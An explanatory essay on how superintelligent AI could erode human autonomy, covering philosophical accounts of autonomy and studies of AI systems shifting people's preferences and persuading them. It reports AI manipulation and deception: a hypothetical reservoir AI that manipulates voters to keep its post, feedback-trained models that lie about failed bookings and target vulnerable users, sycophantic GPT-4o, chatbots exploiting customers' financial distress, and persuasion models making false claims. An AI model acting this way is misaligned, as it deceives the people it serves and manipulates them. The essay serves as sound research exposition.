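# Human autonomy and values in a world of superintelligent AI: manipulation, overshadowing and what could be lost

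## What is meant by losing human autonomy and values?

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it excels in only one domain. Much of the literature on the dangers of superintelligence deals with extinction or a seizure of power. Another worry is that people might live on, healthy and well supplied, but lose control of their own minds, their say over the future, their standing as free people, or any good reason to get up and do things. Some of the ways this could happen involve AI that harms people, but a superintelligence that means well is the harder case for philosophers.

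The worry that people could lose their autonomy to machines is older than the computer. In "The Machine Stops", a short story that E. M. Forster published in 1909, people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies them with air, food, music and conversation by screen. Their lives are comfortable, but babies who look likely to grow up strong are killed. People's muscles waste, they come to find direct experience disgusting, and nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When it breaks down, nobody can mend it, and they die. The Machine has no mind or plans, and people lose their autonomy simply by depending on it.

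Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought humans could end up ranking below machines. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his 1970 remark that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the worry a more practical form in *Human Compatible* (2019). Much of the book is about how to build machines that serve human preferences, but near the end he describes a problem that could remain even if this works. Civilisation lasts because each generation learns it from the one before, and Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this. Once machines can run everything, people lose the practical reason to learn, and after a few generations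 they could not take back the running of their civilisation even if they wanted to. Russell calls this enfeeblement. It is a forecast about incentives, and chess gives some reason to doubt it, since people kept studying the game long after computers beat them. But people study chess because they like it, and it is not obvious that enough of them would study sewage treatment for that reason.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

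As of December 2026, AI systems can do some intellectual work that had defeated the best people, but fail at other work that most people find easy. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct using Lean, a language in which computers check proofs step by step. People dispute how much credit Claude deserves. Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. The long-standing sceptic Marcus (2026) answers in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the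 help of Claude!* that an exceptional mathematician steered the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. Elon Musk took the proof to show that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions and no robot comes close to an untrained eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The International AI Safety Report 2026, which predates the proof, also found uneven abilities, with basic errors in multi-step projects and false information, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Musk is therefore wrong for now by Bostrom's definition, but many people expect superintelligence soon. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October that it could be a year to 18 months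 off, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it "is arriving". Musk and Wang both have money and reputations in the business, which is a reason to discount their claims a little. That reason applies less clearly to the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has given the US Congress "maybe a year" to act. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes alongside him, sees no risk of superintelligence at all and fears the people who control the software. Researchers have also not agreed on a threshold at which superintelligence would count as having arrived.

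### What makes a desire one's own

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own beliefs, values and decisions. It is hard to say what makes a desire one's own, because even a person's own desires come from somewhere, mostly from parents, friends, schools and advertisements. Philosophers have looked for the answer in the person's present attitude to the desire, in the desire's history, and in the society around the person.

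Harry Frankfurt's test in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) is a person's present attitude toward the desire that moves them. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wants some other desire to win, so when he takes the drug, he is moved by a force he does not identify with. The other is glad of his craving and would want it back if it faded. Both have a first-order desire for the drug, but they differ in their second-order volitions, meaning which of their desires they want to act on. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treats autonomy mainly as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. His example is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he later begs for release. Being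 tied up takes away his liberty for an hour but follows his own considered will. Someone who asks an AI system to block her gambling sites, and to refuse if she later pleads for access, is in the same position.

Endorsement has a weakness as a test, because it can itself be implanted. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a craving to gamble and, in the same session, makes him approve of the craving. The man passes Frankfurt's test. Frankfurt accepted results of this kind, but John Christman did not, and in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) he made the history of the desire part of the test. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, and if she can judge this without self-deception or anything that disables her reflection. Suppose one woman loves running because her father used to drag her out at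 dawn, and she is pleased when she learns how the taste began. Another loathes a political party because her news feed served her frightening stories late at night, when she was tired, and she feels cheated when she learns this. Only the runner passes Christman's test, though both women may be equally sure of their feelings today.

Christman's test concerns one person's relation to her own past. Defenders of relational accounts think that self-rule also depends on her relations with other people. Marina Oshana, in "Personal Autonomy and Society" (1998), considers a contented slave. He approves of his life and nobody tricked him into doing so, but another man decides where he lives and whether he may leave, so Oshana denies that he governs himself. Many contributors to *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, stress the more modest point that people need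 certain relationships to acquire the skills of self-rule, such as trust in their own judgment and practice at deciding. This is hard to deny. A child whose AI tutor always has a better answer might never get that practice. Oshana's stronger position seems to imply that a nun who freely vowed obedience does not govern herself, which critics, including Christman, find condescending.

For most human purposes the three accounts agree, which may be why the dispute has lasted so long. They disagree when something can shape both people's desires and their approval of those desires. If a system could do that reliably, a population's contentment with its new tastes would be very poor evidence that the tastes were its own. It would then seem too weak to test autonomy by whether people endorse their desires, regardless of how they acquired them.

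### Preferences, values and two kinds of worth

Preferences differ from values, though everyday speech treats them as the same. A preference is a ranking or choice that a person shows or reports at a given moment. A value is a lasting principle or concern by which the person judges preferences, actions and situations. A man who eats cake at eleven at night shows a preference for cake, but he also values living to see his grandchildren grow up, and by that value he judges the preference to be a bad one. A click or a purchase records only his preference. So a person can lose hold of her values in two ways. Something can replace them, or she can keep them but no longer follow them in her daily choices.

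"Value" can also mean the worth of things. Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, the worth a thing has for what it brings about, from final value, the worth it has for its own sake. A train ticket has instrumental value, and for most people a good friendship has both. The Riemann proof shows why the distinction matters once a machine can deliver results. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, accepts that the proof is very probably right, but he told the Associated Press that when he asked himself whether he understood it, his answer was "Not yet." *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in International Business Times Australia, quotes James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, who was "super excited" and also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. If mathematicians wanted only to know whether the hypothesis is true, they have what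 they wanted, and Maynard's dissatisfaction is a little vain. If understanding why it is true has final value, most of the work remains, and they can still do it. If it was worth something for a person to find the proof, at least half of that chance is gone.

### Four losses

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. "We must preserve individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future," they wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose where the first limit should lie and left society to decide how far machines should exceed human intelligence. That decision depends on what the limit is supposed to protect,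 and their sentence combines several things.

Losing human autonomy and values could mean losing any of four things. The first is control over one's own mind. A person has this when her beliefs and values come from processes she could accept, and loses it through manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits her judgment instead of informing it. The second is influence over the world, which people have when their decisions make a difference to the economy, the culture and the state. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of this influence as AI replaces human participation. The third is freedom as a status. A person lacks it under domination, when some power could interfere in her choices without her control, whether or not it ever does. The fourth, which Altman and Brockman's sentence leaves out, is the point or worth of what people do and feel. It is threatened by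 overshadowing, where AI does whatever people do so much better that their contribution no longer makes a difference to the result.

Risk researchers have not given these equal attention. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks in late 2025. The five that the panel expected to be most severe over the next five years were dangerous capabilities (including persuasion and manipulation), competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. This list partly covers manipulated minds and lost influence, but not the loss of status or of the worth of human activity. The rating scale may partly explain the omission. On it, a catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars of damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democratic norms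 and privacy, and it is hard to say where a world of contented people with nothing to do would fall.

In practice the losses would often arrive together. Wang has warned against a "handover of society" to AI, in a post that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reproduces in part, and in such a handover people would lose influence and status at once. Russell's enfeeblement begins when learning loses its practical point and ends in a loss of influence. But a remedy for one loss may do nothing for another (a ban on manipulative chatbots would not give anyone's work a point), so we should check that the losses are distinct. To do this, we can imagine a woman, Ruth, who builds cellos in a small town and sits on its water board, and change one thing at a time.

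Suppose that when Ruth was in her thirties, an AI companion exploited her loneliness for two years, until she gave up her faith and took up the causes its owner favoured. The owner has since gone bankrupt and the program no longer exists. Ruth approves of her convictions and votes according to them, the board listens to her, good laws protect her from everyone, and musicians want her cellos. Nothing has power over her now. But she came to her convictions through a process she would have fought if she had seen it. Oddly, Frankfurt's account implies that nothing is wrong, because she approves of them.

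Or suppose nobody ever tampered with her, and thousands of separate firms staffed by AI now do nearly all the world's work. None of them can take away her rights, and the courts are sound. But no government needs her labour or her taxes any more, and nothing she or her neighbours decide has any effect beyond the valley. She is like a citizen of a small neutral country in a century that other countries are shaping. Her cellos still matter to the people who play them. Her rights may well not last without influence to defend them, but having rights is still different from having influence.

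In another version of the case, the town has its influence back, but a single superintelligence could overrule the board, close the workshop or rewrite the law at any moment. It never does, and Ruth's life goes as it would have gone without it. Sparrow, who builds on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, would still call her unfree, because she is subject to a power that could interfere whenever it chose, as a pet is even when its owner is kind. Readers who think of freedom as the absence of actual interference will struggle to find anything missing.

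In the final case, voters keep firm control of the machines and can switch them off, but the machines can build a better cello than Ruth's in an afternoon, for free. Ruth voted to allow this. She thinks for herself, nobody coerces her, and she still likes the smell of spruce as she planes it. But no concert sounds better because of her, and a grieving friend gets more comfort from an AI than from her. If building cellos and sitting with the bereaved were worth doing only for their results, there is no longer any point in her doing them. If they were also worth doing for their own sake, she has lost her customers and some of her usefulness, and it is an open question whether she has lost anything else.

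## Why would an AI system change what people want?

In the example of Ruth, her AI companion changed her convictions because its owner favoured certain causes. An owner's purpose is the most familiar reason for an AI system to change what people want, since advertisers and missionaries tried to change what people wanted long before there were computers. A system might also have goals of its own and need people's consent or approval to pursue them. Or it might change people's tastes without either the system or the company intending it, because its designers set it to maximise a score that would be higher if those tastes were different.

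An AI system that needs people's consent could have a reason to change what they want. Suppose a town lets an AI system run its reservoir, and residents vote every year on whether to keep it. Suppose also that training has left the system with a goal it can pursue only while it has the job. It can win the vote by running the reservoir well, or by making residents fonder of automation or more frightened of the engineers who ran things before. If changing residents' attitudes takes less effort, a system that plans well will do that. Requiring the system to always ask permission doesn't solve the problem, because that requirement gives it a reason to influence the people who grant permission. This argument is still mostly theoretical, and it assumes that the system's goals differ from the town's and that it is good at persuasion. The nearest experimental evidence comes from models that researchers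 trained to win approval as an end in itself.

Taste change as a by-product needs no goal beyond the score itself, and researchers have studied it more closely.

### Clicks and predictable people

The best-known argument is in Russell's *Human Compatible*. Social media companies use algorithms to choose what each user sees, and typically design them to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks. An algorithm can do this by learning what each user likes and showing them more of it. Russell points out that it can also change users so that their clicks are easier to predict, which lets it show them little besides what they will click on. He argues that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm that nudges moderates towards an extreme will eventually get more clicks from them. The algorithm can learn to do this without any concept of politics,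 because it tries many sequences of items and training reinforces those that led to more clicks.

Making users more predictable helps a recommendation algorithm only if a click next month counts towards the score for what it shows today. Nora Ammann makes a similar argument about AI assistants in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, an essay in which an assistant improves its guesses by narrowing its user's taste in food to burgers and fries. A researcher on recommender systems objected, in a comment under the essay, that most recommenders are myopic, meaning they choose whatever the user is most likely to click on right now. Clickbait is good at getting that click and may leave the user less predictable afterwards. Even a system that counted later clicks would do just as well with users whose tastes changed unpredictably, so long as nearly anything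 pleased them. Myopic recommenders may still make everyone's viewing more alike, but the commenter regards this as an accident, like the effect of television on people's habits.

The objection weakens Russell's claim about predictability more than his claim about incentives. Russell and his co-authors make the incentive argument more carefully in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022). They argue that a recommender trained to do well over a long period has a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. According to the commenter, many companies are already trying to train recommenders this way.

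Designers also can't count on myopia just because they asked for it, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They considered a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it gets better at predicting, but also because its users' interests have changed or the unpredictable users have left. They used the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a shift can stay hidden, meaning that the algorithm learns as if the incentive weren't there, for instance because it gets no feedback about the later effects of its choices. They worried that a routine change to the training method could reveal the incentive to the algorithm.

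To check, they built small problems that offered a learner an intended way to score well and a hidden one. In one, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gave more reward in the present round, while cooperating raised the reward in the next. They wanted the agent to maximize only the present reward, and a simple learning algorithm did so by defecting. Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The agents now often cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the program compared them, so it copied them. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated in three runs out of five even without population-based training.

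Krueger and his co-authors also built a toy news service, in which an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had built the drift into the toy world, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it. To counter this effect, they rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit later from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the tiny problems but not in the news service.

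### Which of a person's tastes should count?

Engineers usually represent what a person wants as a single reward function, a rule that gives a number to everything the system might do, and they assume that it stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, at each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the person has a taste $\theta_t$, and the system takes an action $a_t$. The action affects the next state and also the next taste, $\theta_{t+1}$. Every taste has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and two tastes may give different numbers to the same action. ("Taste" is shorthand, since $\theta$ also covers the beliefs and moods that affect how people judge things.)

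An instruction to maximise what the person wants over $H$ steps then has more than one meaning. The designer could add up the reward by the taste of each moment,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

or by the taste that the person had at the start,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The formulas differ by one subscript, but they can recommend different policies, meaning rules for choosing actions.

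Suppose an app shows a reader either essays or short clips for ten rounds. Each essay gives him 6 points of satisfaction. Each clip gives him 5 for the first three rounds, but by then his taste has shifted, and from the fourth round each gives him 9. Clips total 3 × 5 + 7 × 9 = 78, against 60 for essays, so a system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will show him clips. By his original taste, though, ten clips are worth only 50, so essays are better. Asking him afterwards won't settle the matter, because he now rates clips 9 and essays 2 and will say he is glad he was shown clips.

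How far ahead the system plans also matters. After four rounds, clips and essays tie at 24, and from the fifth round clips are ahead. An app that plans three rounds ahead has no reason to change the reader's taste, but one that plans ten rounds ahead does. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two tastes and a one-way change between them. If the best average satisfaction after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that maximises the sum of moment-by-moment satisfaction will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead. In this example, the average is 9 after the change and 6 without it.

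Keeping the horizon short doesn't prevent all bad influence, because some of it looks good only over a short horizon. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and a system that optimizes only for the next step doesn't account for that loss. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason.

Carroll and his co-authors compare eight standards that a designer might adopt. The table applies them to the reader, assuming that without the app he would have kept reading essays and his taste would not have changed.

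| Standard | Taste that does the scoring | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one he has at each moment | Clips, 78 to 60 |
| Final reward | The one he ends up with | Clips, 90 to 60 |
| Initial reward | The one he started with | Essays, 60 to 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones he would have had without the app | Essays, 60 to 50 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one he has at each moment, but the app may not alter how his tastes develop | Essays |
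| Myopic reward | His present one, one round at a time | Essays, 6 to 5 |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer declares correct | Whichever the designer's choice favours |
| ParetoUD (unambiguous desirability) | Every taste he could come to have, each of which must rate the result no worse than if the app did nothing | Essays |

A recommender trained for long-run engagement roughly maximises real-time reward. Final reward gives the system even more freedom to change the reader's tastes, because the earlier tastes don't count at all. If the app converts the reader, it can rescore even the first three clips at 9. Carroll and his colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have influenced them.

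The myopic standard rules out slow campaigns to change what people want, but it allows clickbait and makes the system less capable. It is also hard to be sure that a system is myopic, as the prisoner's dilemma experiment showed. A privileged standard works if the designer picks the right taste. One candidate is what the person would want if he knew more and thought faster, but somebody still has to make a moral judgment about what that is.

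Natural shifts reward lets people develop as they would have without the system, but it doesn't aim to help them do better than that. If a man would have become bitter on his own, the system serves his bitterness. The constrained standard and ParetoUD are more cautious still. In most of the paper's examples, the constrained standard only permits the system to do nothing. ParetoUD rules out any policy that would leave the person worse off than without the system, judged by even one of the tastes they could come to have. It rules out the clips because they are worse by the reader's original taste. From the remaining policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one taste without making it worse for another. This protection is attractive, but where tastes conflict sharply, there may be nothing useful left for the system to do.

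### Would it help to score by the original preferences?

Initial reward, which counts only the tastes people start with, seems like the natural remedy. It protects the reader because the system gains nothing by giving people new tastes.

But the same numbers can describe a different case. A girl who is new to music enjoys radio songs at 6 and string quartets at 5. After three rounds of quartets her taste changes, and from then on she enjoys quartets at 9 and the songs at only 2. Under every standard that kept the reader on essays, she would stay with the songs. Most people who wanted to protect the essays would want her to hear the quartets, but no formula that uses only these numbers can favor essays in one case and quartets in the other, because the numbers are the same.

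Carroll and colleagues compare two people, Bob and Diana. A recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and a fitness app can nudge Diana to exercise, which she resents until she gets moving. In both cases, the first intervention scores −100 by the person's original preferences, and later ones score 100 by the new preferences. If Bob's change is bad and Diana's is good, the difference must come from something the model leaves out, such as how the change came about. Philosophers consider this when they ask whether a change in values is legitimate.

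Scoring the system by people's original preferences doesn't remove the incentive to influence them either, and often turns it into an incentive to keep them as they are. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers record his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to draw him back in if he begins to doubt them. A therapy chatbot that learned its patient's preferences at the first session might keep encouraging the habits of thought that led him to seek therapy. Designers could record preferences again every year, but if the system has kept Bob believing in conspiracies, he will probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

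In some cases, the incentive even leads a system to turn people against what they originally wanted. Carroll and his co-authors adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but never gets round to it. An assistant that scores outcomes by this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him to write because it still scores outcomes by his original ambition.

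These are toy cases, with numbers chosen to make each standard fail or become unworkable. They show that such problems are possible, but not how common they would be. The model also has no direct way for a person to judge the change itself, as its creators acknowledge. Diana may want to become someone who enjoys exercise, and the reader may object to an app altering his taste, whatever he thinks of clips. A model that included Frankfurt's second-order volitions could separate some of these cases, but not all of them, because a system might implant the approval too, as the hypnotist did with the gambler. Carroll and his co-authors are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, mostly in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a general theory of how to do it.

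### An experiment with thumbs-up buttons

Researchers can test whether training on approval produces manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model to make its best-rated answers more likely and its worst-rated ones less likely, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

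The experiments used four settings. In the first, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist about something they badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs. In the second, they asked it to book a trip with a tool that always failed, though they couldn't see the failure. In the third, they wanted advice on whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions. At first, the model behaved well nearly everywhere. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling users that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the dangers of smoking, and agreeing with even extreme political views.

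In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers split the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Most had background notes suggesting an independent person, and they rewarded good advice. The rest seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sound advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares, and it did not depend on notes describing the user as gullible. This targeting follows from the scoring, because a model that treats both groups the same way must lose points with one of them.

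In the therapy setting, the model mainly exploited wants that people already had. In the other settings, it came closer to changing what people wanted. Users who asked about smoking were undecided, and the model learned to nudge them towards smoking because simulated users who went ahead had a good time and gave better ratings later in the conversation. In the booking setting, it sometimes asked whether the customer really wanted to go to New York given the weather. If the customer no longer wanted the trip, they wouldn't complain that it hadn't been booked.

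The remedies did not work very well. The researchers made ordinary safety examples up to three quarters of the training data, but in the therapy setting the harmful behaviour hardly fell. The model did score better on standard tests, so anyone relying on those would have thought it safer. The researchers also had a second model veto harmful conversations before the first could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the veto was clearly best, and in the booking setting the model stopped lying but learned to talk customers out of their trips instead. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after the training, and showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of intent,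 because such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the setting with the undecided users unrealistic. The conversations lasted only a turn or two, because training on longer ones was unstable. But they found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to a version with 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can teach a model to find vulnerable users if there are any and if their ratings reward harm. It doesn't show how many real people rate chatbots that way.

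A rough test with real users came a few months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. Its training included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's own tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

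This agrees with Williams and his co-authors that ratings can reward the wrong thing and that routine tests can miss it. But it doesn't fully confirm their findings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, said only that user feedback had probably amplified the problem, and did not report that the model had singled anyone out. Flattery on that scale was also easy to notice, which may be why it lasted only a few days. If a model misbehaved with one user in fifty and gave the rest good advice, complaints would take much longer to add up.

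### When the owner sets the goal

A system's owner can direct it to influence users without waiting for training to discover a weakness in them. A company that puts a chatbot on its website writes standing instructions that customers never see, and one sentence in them can give the chatbot something to sell. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how 15 language models respond to such a sentence. They wrote 540 everyday two-option decisions and first asked every model which option it would recommend without a goal. They then made the other option the company's goal, so any increase in support for it must have come from the instruction.

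In one case, an airline passenger choosing between a 150-dollar voucher and a 420-dollar refund mentions that money is extremely tight. When given no goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the passenger's shortage of money as a reason to take it.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the option rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with one. To test whether the models were targeting weakness, Jiang and colleagues paired each troubled message with another that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." In the open-source models, the goal increased exploitation by 10.4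 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. The models did not target every weakness that a customer revealed, since customers who had nobody to talk to fared no worse than the others, and those who admitted to knowing little fared slightly better than those who claimed to know a lot.

Williams and his co-authors had to train a model before it took advantage of anyone, whereas most of these models did so when asked. But the researchers supplied the customers' messages and measured only what the assistants wrote. Only trials of persuasion on real people can show what people do afterwards. Influencing a choice also doesn't necessarily change what a person wants. A passenger who takes the voucher is 270 dollars worse off, but she presumably still prefers 420 dollars to 150. Changing what she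 wants would take an owner more than one reply, and Ruth's companion took two years.

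## How strongly do AI systems already influence people?

The largest persuasion trials have dealt with politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across the set-ups, they moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no such conversation. This could mean that everyone moved a little or that some people moved a long way. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

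Hackenburg and his co-authors found that larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also did their own post-training, in which they trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies per turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, but added much less to commercial models. Such small models can often run on a laptop, so a campaign or a fraudster wouldn't need a leading AI company's permission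 to use one.

Personalising messages by telling the model about a participant's opinions, age, party and so on added surprisingly little, never more than one point. Models told to recast the argument in the listener's own moral terms or, like political canvassers, to draw people out about their experiences were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

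But the claims were not always true. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims across all the conversations as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under its other instructions. The training that made open-source models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make up its facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. More likely, models make more mistakes when they produce claims faster.

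Whether this threatens people's control of their own minds depends on why the claims work. Someone who changes her mind after weighing twenty facts has used her judgment. But if she gives in because there are twenty of them, she has treated the number of facts as proof of a strong case, and a system that relied on this would be manipulating her. The trials can't show which of these happened.

### Against champion debaters

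Several of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held typed conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were given paid time to research them. They also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 87 members of the public selected from 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

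| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points above the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
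| AI at a debater's speed and length | None | About 9.7 |
| AI at full speed | None | About 13 |

By the researchers' main estimate, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the AI was on average. Among participants who initially opposed a view, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people.

To help them catch up with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters received coaching. They could argue with the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

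The AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. These systems therefore seem to be about as persuasive as a very good debater at the same pace and length, and to win because they can write so much more. The rules of the experiment also helped the AI a little, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer.

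Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, and false claims were associated with as much persuasion as true ones. This is more worrying than the debaters' defeat for anyone who hopes that people will protect themselves by thinking critically.

People can state an opinion without giving anything up, so the last experiment involved money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. However, giving away part of a pound one has just received is a small sacrifice, and the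 canvassers had to type, although they normally speak to people.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed political issues rated those issues again, most of them ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Even a small lasting effect from a single conversation is a little surprising. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

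### Does trying to manipulate people work?

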